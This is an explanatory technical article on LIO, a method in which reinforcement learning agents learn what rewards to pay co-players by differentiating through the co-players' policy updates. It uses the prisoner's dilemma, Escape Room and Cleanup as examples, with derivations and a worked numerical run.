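# Learning incentive functions by differentiating through a co-player's learning update

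## Why is it hard for an agent to learn which rewards to give another learner?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behavior to get more reward in future. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's reward depends on what the others do. Often, when each agent does what is best for itself, all of them end up worse off. One family of remedies, called peer incentivization, lets agents give rewards to each other, and the recipient learns from these rewards as it would from any others.

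That leaves open what to pay for and how much. Yang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, proposed that the paying agent should learn this too. Their method, LIO, gives an agent an incentive function, which is a neural network separate from the part of the agent that chooses actions. The network takes in what the agent observes, including other agents' actions, and outputs the rewards the agent pays them. The paying agent is the giver, and the agent that receives the payment and learns from it is the recipient. Extrinsic reward is reward that comes from the environment rather than from other agents.

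LIO trains the incentive function by calculating how payments change the recipient's next learning update. It would seem simpler to add "pay the other agent" to an agent's possible actions and use ordinary reinforcement learning to train it when to pay. Whether that works depends on which consequences of an action ordinary reinforcement learning takes into account.

### Policies, returns and updates

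The usual formal setting is the Markov game, which Michael Littman proposed in 1994 as a framework for multi-agent learning. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical definition. In each of a set of states, every player picks an action, and the state and the joint action determine the probabilities of the next state. Each player $i$ then receives its own reward, $r^i(s, a^1, \dots, a^N)$. In the partially observable version, a player sees only an observation $o^i$ of the state. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017) notes that the payoff tables of elementary game theory are the special case with one state that both players see in full. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) still starts from the same definition.

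A policy, written $\pi(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of each action for each observation. In the work discussed here it is a neural network with parameters $\theta$. Play runs in episodes, each with a beginning and an end. The return from time $t$ is the sum of the rewards that the agent collects from then until the end of the episode, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

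$$G_t = \sum_{l=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,l-t}\, r_l$$

The agent's aim is to make its expected return from the start of an episode as large as possible. Policy gradient methods pursue that aim by playing an episode and then changing the parameters:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)\, G_t$$

The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_t)$ is the direction to move the parameters to make the action just taken more probable. The formula multiplies that direction by $G_t$, the return that followed the action, and the learning rate $\beta$ scales the step. A large positive return therefore makes the action more likely, and a negative return makes it less likely. Most implementations subtract a baseline, which estimates the return the agent usually gets from that position, from $G_t$, so that an action becomes more likely when its return is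 higher than usual. Each such change of parameters is a policy update, and the formula is the agent's learning rule.

The sum in $G_t$ stops at the end of the episode, so it leaves out anything that happens in later episodes. This does no harm when an agent learns alone in a fixed environment, because nothing in the environment carries over from one episode to the next. When other agents are also learning, the changes to their parameters do carry over. *Gifting in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lupu and Precup, 2020) makes the general point that in multi-agent learning, the distribution of future states and rewards comes to depend on the entire training process of every other agent.

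### The social dilemma and three test games

In a social dilemma, agents that each pursue their own return produce a poor outcome for everybody. The standard example has two players, who each cooperate or defect. The payoffs are $R$ for mutual cooperation, $P$ for mutual defection, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator and $S$ for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if $T > R > P > S$. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) uses the customary names greed for $T > R$ and fear for $P > S$. For the repeated game, it also requires $2R > T + S$, so that taking turns exploiting each other does not beat steady cooperation.

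The version that recurs in the literature on learned incentives has these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | -1, -1 | -3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, -3 | -2, -2 |

Here cooperating always lowers a player's payoff by 1. The player gets -1 instead of 0 against a cooperator, and -3 instead of -2 against a defector. In a single round, the slope of a player's expected payoff with respect to its probability of cooperating is therefore -1 everywhere, so on average each policy update makes cooperation less likely. Two such learners end up with a joint payoff of -4 per round, although they could get -2 by cooperating. Better gradient estimators do not help because, as Altmann and colleagues note, modern refinements of the policy gradient still optimize only each agent's own return. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, an episode lasts five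 rounds, and each agent sees what both players did in the previous round.

Escape Room, which the same researchers devised, is a simpler version of the problem. ER(N, M) has N players and three positions: a start, a lever and a door. A player who goes through the door gets +10 and ends the episode, but the door opens only if M other players are at the lever. A player gets -1 for moving to the lever or to a closed door, and 0 for staying put. If nobody gets out, the episode ends after five steps. In ER(2,1), the smallest case, the best joint return is 9, because one player gets -1 at the lever and the other gets +10 at the door. In ER(3,2), two players must pull the lever for the third, so the best joint return is 10 - 2 = 8. When M players pull the lever and all the others leave together, the total is $10(N-M) - M$.

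Nobody wants to be the one at the lever. A player who expects the other to head for the door loses 1 by pulling and nothing by staying at the start. A payment of slightly more than 1 would change this, and the door is worth so much that the winner could easily afford it. A payment of 2, for instance, leaves the lever-puller with +1 and the winner with +8. The sum is still 9, since a payment between players only moves reward around. (If the payment comes from a central designer, and the designer's score deducts it, the best attainable score is lower by about 1 for every lever-puller.)

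The third game, Cleanup, comes from Hughes and colleagues. Agents move on a grid and get +1 for each apple they collect. The apples grow in a field watered by an aquifer some distance away. As waste builds up in the aquifer, the apples' growth rate falls linearly until it reaches zero at a certain waste level. Each episode begins just past that level, so no apples appear until an agent goes to clean the aquifer. Cleaning itself earns no reward, and while one agent cleans, the others can stay in the field and collect apples.

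Hughes and colleagues tested whether Cleanup was a social dilemma. They trained some agents that could not clean and others with a small group reward that encouraged cleaning, then compared the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors for each number of cooperators. Full cooperation beat full defection, yet an individual gained by free-riding, as a social dilemma requires. Their game had five players. Yang and colleagues used smaller maps, of 7 by 7 and 10 by 10 cells, and made the dilemma harsher by fixing every agent's orientation, so that an agent has to walk to the river to clean and cannot do it from among the apples. The optimum in Cleanup can't be worked out directly from the rules, as it can in Escape Room, so they trained a single controller on the agents' joint reward and used its score as an approximate upper bound. It is still clear that in a good pair, one agent cleans and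 the other harvests.

### Paying as an ordinary action

Designers who control all the agents can avoid these dilemmas by changing the agents' rewards. They can train every agent on the group's total reward or, as Hughes and colleagues did, reduce an agent's reward whenever it is higher or lower than the others'. But agents that belong to different owners may not accept such changes. One agent can give another extra rewards without this consent, because the recipient can stay as selfish as it was.

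Lupu and Precup were the first to study the simplest way for agents to learn to reward each other, which they named gifting. They gave each agent an action that rewards another agent, and left a standard learning algorithm to discover when to use it. In their zero-sum variant, an agent that sends a gift of value $g$ immediately loses $g$. They tested gifting on Harvest, a game where ten agents share apples that stop regrowing wherever the agents strip an area bare. Agents without gifting went through a long collapse of the apple stock before recovering. Agents with zero-sum gifting had only a slight dip, and reached their best performance nearly 2,000 episodes earlier.

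So a give-reward action can help, but the result is weak evidence that the agents had learned which behavior to reward. Each gift was split equally among all agents within range, and agents could not tell each other apart. Early in training, they gave gifts more often than they collected apples. Two other variants, in which gifts came from a separate budget without reducing the giver's own reward, did no better than having no gifts.

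Theory gives a reason for doubt as well. Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, took an arbitrary one-shot game and let each player choose, together with its move, a gift $g_i \geq 0$ to be split among the other players. Player $i$'s payoff then changes by

$$\sigma_i = -g_i + \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j$$

The second term does not depend on anything player $i$ does, so a player always does strictly better by making the same move without giving a gift. The pure-strategy equilibria of the game with gifts are therefore exactly those of the original game, with every gift at zero. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is still mutual defection.

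Wang and colleagues nevertheless found a use for gifts in the Stag Hunt, where hunting together gives each player 2, foraging yields a safe 1, and hunting alone brings a heavy loss. Hunting together is already an equilibrium, so the only difficulty is reaching it. Gifts early in training reduce the risk of hunting, so more runs reach that equilibrium, and the agents then stop giving. A prisoner's dilemma has no good equilibrium to reach, so gifts can help only if they depend on what the recipient does and the giver keeps them up long enough for the recipient to learn from them.

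### The delayed effect

Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this problem, as Yang and colleagues show using ER(2,1). The game has two players, A1 and A2. Alongside its normal move, A1 can send 2 units of reward to A2, which reduces its own reward by the same amount. A1 also sees A2's action before choosing its own. These conditions are very favorable to A1. To simplify the arithmetic, we also assume that everything happens in one step.

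A2, which is still exploring, happens to go to the lever. A1 sees this, goes to the door and collects 10. If A1 also gives A2 a reward of 2, A1 finishes with 8 and A2 with -1 + 2 = 1. Otherwise, A1 finishes with 10 and A2 with -1.

Now both agents update. A2's learning rule multiplies the direction "more lever" by +1 if A1 paid and by -1 if it didn't, so the payment makes A2 more likely to choose the lever again instead of less likely, as a sensible giver would want. But A1's learning rule uses only A1's own return, which is 8 after paying and 10 after not paying. A2 had already chosen the lever when the payment arrived, so the payment couldn't change A2's choice in this episode, and A1's update counts it as a loss of 2.

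The benefit to A1 comes later. Suppose A2 pulled the lever in 10 episodes out of 100, and the update that includes A1's reward raises this to 12. A1 can then expect an extra 0.2 per episode at the door, and if the change lasts, ten episodes make up for the reward it gave away. But the A1 update that counts the reward it gave away includes none of this gain. The gain appears in the returns of later episodes, where the learning rule credits it to A1's actions in those episodes. In practice the lag is long, because a single update changes a policy only slightly, and A2 needs many updates before it visibly behaves differently.

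The argument assumes that a payment affects the recipient only through learning. If A2 already had a policy of pulling the lever at step two when it received a payment at step one, A1 could see the benefit within the episode. Wang and colleagues mention that repeated games may have equilibria in which one agent's behavior depends on receiving a gift. But the recipient must first learn such a policy, and it will do so only if somebody has been paying it in the right pattern.

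### When ordinary learning might still succeed

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) considers the same difficulty for a central designer that rewards all the agents, and describes how a standard learner could overcome it by chance. The designer gives a certain reward in one episode. The agents update, and some episodes later their changed behavior brings the designer a good return. If the designer happens to give the same reward again in that later episode, its learning rule correctly credits the reward, although the return came from giving it in the earlier episode. The paper calls this "serendipity". In its Escape Room tests, only one of eight runs with such a designer succeeded, and that run used the random seed that the researchers had used for tuning.

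The example of A1 and A2 shows how fragile this is, since success depends on the order in which chance events occur. Once A2 has begun to pull the lever, A1 gets 8 in an episode where it pays, well above what it was used to, so the update reinforces paying. But if A1 skips the payment in that episode, it gets 10, and the update reinforces skipping even more strongly. A2 then learns from an unpaid trip to the lever and begins to drift back to the start.

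Learning which rewards to give is easier in some environments. In a simulated economy where the designer sets tax rates, agents earn income under any tax schedule, so the designer always receives some signal that tracks their behavior, even if it arrives an episode late. Yang and colleagues give this as the reason the standard learner lagged less there than in the other two games. In Escape Room, by contrast, a reward must exceed a threshold to change behavior. A reward of 0.5 for pulling the lever still leaves the puller worse off than staying put, so a designer that tries it learns nothing about whether 1.1 would have worked.

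One could also lengthen the giver's horizon, so that one episode for the giver spans many episodes and updates for the recipient. The giver's return then includes the effects of the rewards it gives. Yang and colleagues built such a giver in 2020 for a two-player Escape Room with fixed roles. It learned, but slowly, because it got one piece of feedback for each long stretch of play. The recipient also had to be a fast, simple learner to keep those stretches tolerably short.

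LIO avoids the wait because A2's learning rule is a known kind of formula, and A1's incentive is one of the terms in it, inside the return $G_t$. If A1 has the formula, it can calculate how a slightly larger incentive would change A2's updated parameters. From the next episode, which A2 plays with its updated policy, A1 can estimate how such a change would affect its own extrinsic reward. A1 multiplies the two to determine whether to raise or lower the incentive.

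## How can an agent compute the effect of its rewards on a co-player's next policy?

Yang and colleagues first derive LIO's calculation assuming that the giver knows the recipient's policy parameters and learning rule exactly. They later let the giver estimate the recipient's policy instead.

### From the payment to the updated policy

Call the giver $i$ and the recipient $j$, and let $\eta^i$ stand for the parameters of the giver's incentive function. At each time step, once all agents have disclosed their actions, this function turns the giver's observation $o^i_t$ and the others' actions $a^{-i}_t$ into one payment for each of them. The recipient's total reward is its extrinsic reward plus whatever the others pay it:

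$$r^j_t = r^{j,\text{env}}_t + \sum_{i \neq j} r^j_{\eta^i}(o^i_t, a^{-i}_t)$$

The recipient computes its return $G^j_t$ from these total rewards and makes the usual policy update. With $d^j_t$ as shorthand for $\nabla_{\theta^j} \log \pi^j(a^j_t \mid o^j_t)$, the direction that makes the action at step $t$ more likely, the update is

$$\hat\theta^j = \theta^j + \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} d^j_t\, G^j_t(\eta^i)$$

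The giver's parameters $\eta^i$ now appear inside the return. Differentiating with respect to them gives

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j = \beta \sum_{t=0}^{T} d^j_t\, \big(\nabla_{\eta^i} G^j_t\big)^{\top}$$

This measures how the recipient's updated policy parameters would differ if the giver had paid slightly different amounts. The extrinsic rewards contribute nothing to $\nabla_{\eta^i} G^j_t$ because the episode is over and a change in $\eta^i$ can't alter them. The gradient therefore contains only derivatives of the incentive network's outputs, which the giver can compute because the network belongs to it. A payment at the fifth step also counts towards the return from every earlier step, so it reinforces the recipient's four earlier actions too, and the formula accounts for this side effect.

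The derivative also leaves out how the giver's earlier payments influenced the starting parameters $\theta^j$ through previous updates. Yang and colleagues treat $\theta^j$ as given because those payments belong to earlier episodes. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, van Hasselt and Silver, 2018), which LIO's training procedure draws on, gives the full derivative for a single agent. That derivative includes a matrix for how each update depends on the parameters before it, and the matrix is too large to compute in practice. The paper instead uses a running trace of recent updates that decays at a rate $\mu$ between 0 and 1. With $\mu = 0$, only the latest update counts, as in LIO's derivative. Xu and colleagues say this may often be sufficient. *Discovery of Useful Questions as Auxiliary Tasks* (2019) uses the word "myopic" for judging a parameter after a single update. LIO credits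 a payment only with the effect of one update on one episode.

### From the updated policy to the giver's return

After the update, all agents play a new episode, $\hat\tau$, with their new policies. (The hats mark everything that comes after the update.) The giver's objective is

$$J^i = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t\, \hat r^{\,i,\text{env}}_t\right] - \alpha L(\eta^i, \tau^i)$$

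where $L$ is the discounted sum of what the giver paid out in the first episode, and $\alpha$ is the weight on that cost. The objective contains only the giver's extrinsic reward, because the giver's policy already learns from any payments it receives from others.

The gradient of $L$ is easy to compute, since it involves only the giver's own network. The extrinsic term depends on $\eta^i$ through the recipients' updated parameters and in no other way, as the giver does not pay itself. The chain rule therefore gives one product for each recipient:

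$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \sum_{j \neq i} \big(\nabla_{\eta^i} \hat\theta^j\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$$

The payments' effect on the recipient's parameters is already worked out above. The other factor is those parameters' effect on the giver's return:

$$\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} \log \hat\pi^j(\hat a^j \mid \hat o^j)\; Q^{i}(\hat s, \hat{\mathbf a})\right]$$

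Here $Q^i$ is the giver's expected extrinsic return after the joint action $\hat{\mathbf a}$ in state $\hat s$. The formula is the recipient's ordinary policy gradient with the giver's return in place of the recipient's, so it shows which changes to the recipient's policy would increase the giver's return. The giver can estimate this gradient from the new episode, using the return the giver collected after each of the recipient's actions. It doesn't need a model of the environment, because the transition probabilities do not depend on the recipient's parameters and drop out of the derivation.

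Writing $v^j$ for $\nabla_{\hat\theta^j} J^i$ and regrouping the terms makes the result easier to read:

$$\nabla_{\eta^i} J^i = \beta \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Big(v^j \cdot d^j_t\Big)\, \nabla_{\eta^i} G^j_t$$

The number in the large brackets is positive if making action $a^j_t$ more likely would have moved the recipient's parameters in a direction that benefits the giver. The gradient then raises the incentives that count towards the return from that action. If the number is negative, the gradient lowers them.

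### The lever in numbers

The one-step version of ER(2,1), in which A2 either pulls the lever or stays where it is, illustrates how much a reward can change A2's policy. A single parameter $\theta$ sets A2's probability of pulling, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, so $\nabla_\theta \log \pi(\text{pull}) = 1-p$. Suppose that $p$ is 0.1, A2's learning rate is 0.25, and A1 gives A2 a reward of 2 for pulling. If A2 pulls, its total reward is $-1 + 2 = 1$. Its update then raises $\theta$ by $0.25 \times 0.9 \times 1 = 0.225$, which raises its probability of pulling from 0.1 to about 0.122.

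One more unit of payment would have raised A2's parameter $\theta$ by a further $0.25 \times 0.9 = 0.225$. In the next episode, A1 collects 10 at the door if A2 pulls and 0 if it doesn't, so A1's expected extrinsic return is $10\hat p$. The slope of that return with respect to $\hat\theta$ is $10\,\hat p(1-\hat p)$, or about 1.07. Multiplying 0.225 by 1.07 gives about 0.24, so if A1 had paid 2.1 instead of 2, its expected extrinsic return in the next episode would have been about 0.024 higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have counted the extra 0.1 that A1 paid but not this effect on its later return.

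The calculation also works for payments that are too small to change what A2 prefers. With a payment of 0.5, A2 still loses 0.5 by pulling, so its update makes pulling less likely. With 0.6, its probability of pulling would fall by less. The derivative is therefore positive, which leads A1 to raise the payment even below the threshold of 1, where trial and error gives no signal.

### The training loop

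Yang and colleagues' Algorithm 1 puts the steps in this order:

1. Initialize the policy parameters $\theta^i$ and the incentive parameters $\eta^i$ of every agent.
2. Begin an iteration by playing an episode $\tau$ with the current policies, while the incentive functions pay out rewards.
3. Update every recipient's policy on its total reward, which gives $\hat\theta^j$.
4. Play a new episode $\hat\tau$ with the updated policies.
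5. Update every giver's incentive function by gradient ascent on $J^i$, which gives $\hat\eta^i$.
6. Replace $\theta^i$ with $\hat\theta^i$ and $\eta^i$ with $\hat\eta^i$ for all agents, and return to step 2.

In a symmetric game, every agent both gives and receives rewards, so each one goes through steps 3 and 5. Policies and incentive functions each get one update per iteration, which is the main practical difference from the giver with a lengthened horizon.

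The policies learn only from the episode in step 2. The new episode in step 4 is for evaluating the payments, so half of the experience does not train the policies. The single-agent method of Xu and colleagues used each trajectory both to update the policy and to evaluate an earlier update.

In the prisoner's dilemma and Escape Room, the recipients in step 3 use the policy gradient given above. In Cleanup they use an actor-critic method, in which a second network (the critic) learns to estimate the return from each state. The update replaces $G_t$ with the reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current one. This reward includes the payments, so the derivation still applies. In all three games, the policies take plain gradient steps, without the momentum and rescaling that popular optimizers add, so the giver has a shorter formula to differentiate.

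### Letting software do the chain rule

The payments' effect on a recipient's parameters is a matrix, with a row for every parameter of the recipient's policy and a column for every parameter of the incentive function. Programmers can avoid building it. Automatic differentiation software records the operations that lead from some numbers to a result, as a computation graph, and then applies the chain rule backwards along the record. Yang and colleagues give the software this loss to minimize:

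$$\text{Loss}(\eta^i) = -\sum_{t=0}^{T} \hat G^{\,i,\text{env}}_t \sum_{j \neq i} \log \hat\pi^j(\hat a^j_t \mid \hat o^j_t)$$

This loss is used only for its gradient, and its value has no meaning by itself. A gradient descent step on the loss is, on average, a step up the extrinsic part of $J^i$. The factor $\hat G^{\,i,\text{env}}_t$ is the giver's discounted extrinsic return from step $t$ onwards. The software treats this return and the actions $\hat a^j_t$ as fixed values from the new episode.

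The giver's parameters $\eta^i$ enter the right-hand side only through $\hat\theta^j$, the parameters of the updated policy $\hat\pi^j$, so the code has to keep $\hat\theta^j$ as an expression that contains $\eta^i$. Ordinary training code instead overwrites the old policy weights with new numbers and loses the record of how the giver's rewards helped to produce them. The software would then find no path from the loss back to $\eta^i$, and the extrinsic part of the gradient would be zero. Only the cost term would remain, and it always pushes the giver's rewards down.

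The usual solution is to write the recipient's update as a function that returns new parameters. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) includes code with this structure for a single agent. One function computes the learner's loss from the policy parameters and the adjustable parameters, another applies several updates and returns the updated parameters, and a third evaluates them on a separate trajectory. The program then differentiates through the whole sequence with respect to the adjustable parameters.

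Researchers still use the approach in multi-agent settings. In *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), agents decide whether to help one another based on reputations, and an agent's behavior affects its own reward only through many other agents' judgments. The method treats the whole society as one computation graph and differentiates each agent's reward through its peers' rules for evaluating others. Learners that had to find the link between behavior and reward by sampling typically learned policies that gave the same output in every situation.

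### Online cross-validation

In Yang and colleagues' method, the agents play a new episode before the giver adjusts its incentive function, even though the giver could work out the update's likely effect from the old episode. This follows a principle called online cross-validation, which they take from Sutton (1992), *Adapting Bias by Gradient Descent*. The principle involves judging a parameter by data gathered after the learning step it influenced, while learning continues.

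Sutton's problem was how to set learning rates. His learner is linear and has a separate learning rate for each input. With a single input $x$, weight $w$ and target $y$, the prediction is $wx$ and the error is $\delta = y - wx$. The learner changes its weight to $w' = w + \kappa\,\delta x$, where $\kappa$ is the learning rate. The next example brings a new input $x'$ and a new error $\delta' = y' - w'x'$. Differentiating the new squared error with respect to the old learning rate gives

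$$-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial (\delta')^2}{\partial \kappa} = \delta' x' \cdot \delta x$$

If the inputs are positive and both errors have the same sign, the weight did not move far enough, and a higher $\kappa$ would have been better. If the sign has flipped, the weight moved too far. Sutton's full algorithm, IDBD, adjusts all the learning rates by gradient descent, and he interpreted it as an incremental form of hold-one-out cross-validation. Ordinary cross-validation trains a learner on some of the data and tests it on the rest. In a stream of examples, each new example can serve as the test because it has not yet influenced the weights. On tasks that changed over time, IDBD did better than the same learner with the ordinary rule and found the optimal learning rates.

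The principle applies to more than learning rates, as *Step-size Optimization for Continual Learning* (2024) points out, and Xu and colleagues gave it a general form. Their agent updates its policy on one sample of experience, measures the new policy on the next sample, and then adjusts parameters of its own learning rule, such as the discount factor. In 2018, this method set a new record on a benchmark of 57 Atari games. *Role-Adaptive Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same chain rule, with the starting parameters held fixed, to train a coefficient in a single agent's loss. In LIO, the adjustable parameters belong to the agent giving rewards, while the recipient takes the learning step, and the giver judges that step by its own reward.

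Yang and colleagues tested whether waiting for the new episode helps by building a version of LIO that uses one episode to update both the recipient and the incentive function. This version uses importance sampling, which reweights the events of the old episode by how much more or less likely they are under the updated policy. In an Escape Room with fixed roles, where A1 can only go to the door and A2 can only pull the lever, A1's reward was clearly lower and more variable than with the original LIO, and A1 gave A2 a larger incentive than necessary. The comparison covers one small game, but it fits the reasoning that an old episode contains little information about behavior that becomes common only after the update.

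### The bilevel view

One can also describe the procedure as approximately solving a bilevel optimization problem, where one optimization contains another. The giver chooses an incentive function at the upper level, and the recipients optimize their policies under it at the lower level. The giver's choice is good if it does well once the recipients have responded.

Taken literally, this means that each recipient finds a best policy for the payments on offer. Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, study this problem for one leader who makes side payments to several followers. They explain that the direct method is hard because the derivative of the leader's objective involves the inverse of a Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every policy parameter. For a policy with 5,000 parameters, that matrix has 25 million entries, and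 the leader would need a new inverse at every iteration. To avoid the inverse, they express the followers' optimality as a constraint. The followers' total value under the chosen policies must be at least as high as the best they could achieve, and the algorithm then needs only first derivatives.

LIO avoids the inverse more crudely, by replacing the best response with a single learning step. It needs no second derivatives of the recipient's policy network, because the payments enter the update only as multipliers. In a problem like the lever, the single step also helps because it responds to every small change in the payment. A2's best response is to always pull if the payment exceeds 1 and never pull if it is lower, so A1's return has zero slope on both sides of that threshold.

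Yang and colleagues' method has a weaker convergence guarantee than Wei and colleagues'. Wei and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the leader's objective. Their proof requires that no follower's actions affect another follower's situation, which rules out social dilemmas, and their algorithm assumes the followers' decision problems are known. Yang and colleagues prove convergence only for a simple prisoner's dilemma, not for general Markov games, because every agent's policy and incentive function learn from different episodes and each affects the others through the recipients' updates.

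### A separate network with a bounded output

LIO keeps the incentive function separate from the policy because the two learn in different ways and from different consequences. The policy chooses moves and learns by reinforcement learning from the rewards that follow within the episode. The incentive function sets the rewards given to other agents and learns from the gradient through the recipients' updates. If a single network did both, the rewards given away would also count against the policy, although the policy doesn't determine them. Separation also lets the giver act in its own interest while it influences others. In Cleanup, for example, a harvester can stay among the apples and reward another agent for cleaning the river. In LOLA, an earlier method, an agent shapes a co-player's learning through its own actions, so its policy has to both earn reward and influence others.

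The incentive function also has more information than the policy, since it receives the other agents' current actions. In Escape Room, its inputs are all agents' positions, the actions they have just chosen and the total incentive rewards each has received so far in the episode. In Cleanup, it receives an image of the map and a list of which agents have just fired their cleaning beam. The incentive function is a small network with two hidden layers, of 64 and 16 units for Escape Room and 16 and 8 units for the prisoner's dilemma.

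The output layer has one unit for each agent. Each unit passes its value through a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the network multiplies the result by a maximum payment $R_{\max}$. The program then sets the agent's payment to itself to zero. $R_{\max}$ is 3 in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 in Escape Room and Cleanup. Yang and colleagues chose these values so that a payment could outweigh any penalty or lost opportunity that comes with cooperating. (The paper's appendix describes the last layer for Cleanup as linear, which fits the main text only if the sigmoid comes after it.)

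With this design, an agent can reward a co-player but cannot penalize it, because all incentives are positive. Whoever sets $R_{\max}$ also has to know roughly how much reward the recipient loses by cooperating, because with an $R_{\max}$ below 1 no giver could make the lever worth pulling. The sigmoid is also nearly flat at its ends. At 1% of the maximum reward, its slope is about 1/25 of the slope in the middle, so an incentive function that has drifted close to zero is slow to move away from it.

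### Why recipients have to keep exploring

A giver rewards only the actions that recipients take. If A2 never goes to the lever, no reward for pulling it enters A2's return, and the derivative of A2's update with respect to that reward is zero. The gradient also depends on the new episode for information about what a pull is worth to A1. In the one-step example, A2 pulls with probability 0.1 in the first episode and about 0.12 in the next, so it pulls in both in only about one iteration in 80. Without a baseline, the gradient from the other iterations does not raise A1's reward for pulling. If A2's probability of pulling were 0.01, it would pull in both episodes in roughly one iteration in 10,000.

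Yang and colleagues therefore put a floor under exploration. Agents do not act on the learned policy $\pi$ directly but on a mixture,

$$\tilde\pi(a \mid s) = (1-\epsilon)\,\pi(a \mid s) + \frac{\epsilon}{|\mathcal A|}$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ is the number of available actions. Each action then has a probability of at least $\epsilon/|\mathcal A|$, whatever the policy has learned. In two-player Escape Room, $\epsilon$ falls from 0.5 to 0.1 over the first 1,000 episodes and stays there. With three actions, a player who has learned never to pull the lever still chooses it about 3% of the time, or at least once in about 16% of full five-step episodes. For three players, the floor is higher, at 0.3. In the prisoner's dilemma, $\epsilon$ falls from 1, which means completely random play, to 0.01 over 5,000 episodes.

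Exploration still matters after the agents have learned to cooperate. In the 7 by 7 version of Cleanup, Yang and colleagues tested a harvester's incentive function at intervals against scripted agents. At several points up to episode 35,000, it gave much larger rewards for cleaning waste than for firing the beam and missing. After 40,000 episodes, it also rewarded misses. By then its training partner was cleaning successfully every time, so training no longer included the misses needed to maintain the distinction. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation and point to Escape Room, where higher exploration floors went together with correct incentives through the end of training.

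### What the computation costs

The gradient has one term for each recipient, so a giver's computation grows in proportion to the number of agents it can reward. If every agent can reward every other, there are $N(N-1)$ giver-recipient pairs, which is 2 for two agents and 20 for five. Yang and colleagues tested LIO on ER(5,3), where three players have to pull the lever for the other two, and LIO reached the best possible joint return of 17.

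The compute needed for each term depends on the size of the recipient's network, because the giver has to differentiate through an update of that network. The policies in Escape Room have two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, so this takes little compute, but it may take a lot for larger networks. *In-Loop Meta-Learning with Gradient-Alignment Reward* (2021) measured the overhead of differentiating through every training step of an image classifier, and estimated that a direct implementation could lengthen a run from a weekend to more than half a month.

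## What does the calculation do in a prisoner's dilemma?

The prisoner's dilemma is simple enough that LIO's calculation can be done by hand. Yang and colleagues solve a version in which the players remember nothing from one round to the next, so a policy is a single number, the probability of cooperating. An incentive function is two numbers, the reward a player gives the other for cooperating and the reward for defecting.

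### Two short formulas

Let the recipient cooperate with probability $p$ and the giver with probability $q$. With the payoffs -1, -3, 0 and -2, the recipient's expected payoff per round is $-2 - p + 2q$, and the giver's is $-2 - q + 2p$. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does.

The giver pays $e_C$ if the recipient cooperates and $e_D$ if it defects, which adds $p\,e_C + (1-p)\,e_D$ to the recipient's expected reward. The slope of the total with respect to $p$ is $e_C - e_D - 1$, and the recipient's policy update follows that slope:

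$$\hat p = p + a\,(e_C - e_D - 1)$$

The step size $a$ combines the recipient's learning rate with a factor $1/(1-\gamma)$, which comes from adding up discounted rewards over infinitely many rounds. Without payments, $p$ falls by $a$ at every update. Only the difference between the two payments affects the update, so a giver that pays 2 for either action doesn't change it.

One more unit of $e_C$ raises $\hat p$ by $a$, and one more unit of $e_D$ lowers it by $a$. Each unit of $\hat p$ is worth 2 to the giver, which gets -1 instead of -3 if it cooperates itself and 0 instead of -2 if it defects. If $b$ is the giver's own step size, its update is

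$$e_C \leftarrow e_C + 2ab, \qquad e_D \leftarrow e_D - 2ab$$

Neither $p$ nor $q$ appears here, so the payments move by the same amount every time. *On Learning Stable Cooperation in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with Paid Incentives* (Sun, Pieroth et al., 2022) points out that this results from these particular payoffs. In a general prisoner's dilemma, the factor 2 becomes $q(R-S) + (1-q)(T-P)$, where $q$ is the giver's updated probability. Both $R-S$ and $T-P$ are positive in every prisoner's dilemma, so the payments move at varying speeds but always in the same direction.

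### A worked run

With $a = 0.1$ and $b = 1$, each payment moves by 0.2 per iteration. Two LIO agents each start with a cooperation probability of 0.5 and payments of zero. They behave identically throughout, so one value of each quantity describes both.

In the first iteration the gap is 0 and $p$ falls to 0.4. The payments then move apart to 0.2 and -0.2, but this gap of 0.4 is still too small to make cooperation the better choice, and $p$ falls again to 0.34. It reaches its lowest point, 0.32, in iteration 3. From iteration 4 the gap exceeds 1, so cooperation is the better choice and $p$ rises. It returns to 0.5 in iteration 6 and reaches 1 in iteration 9.

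A negative $e_D$ is a fine for defecting, which the algebra in the proof permits but LIO's incentive network cannot impose. If $e_D$ stays at zero, the gap grows half as fast:

| Iteration | $p$ if $e_D$ can go below zero | $p$ if $e_D$ stops at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
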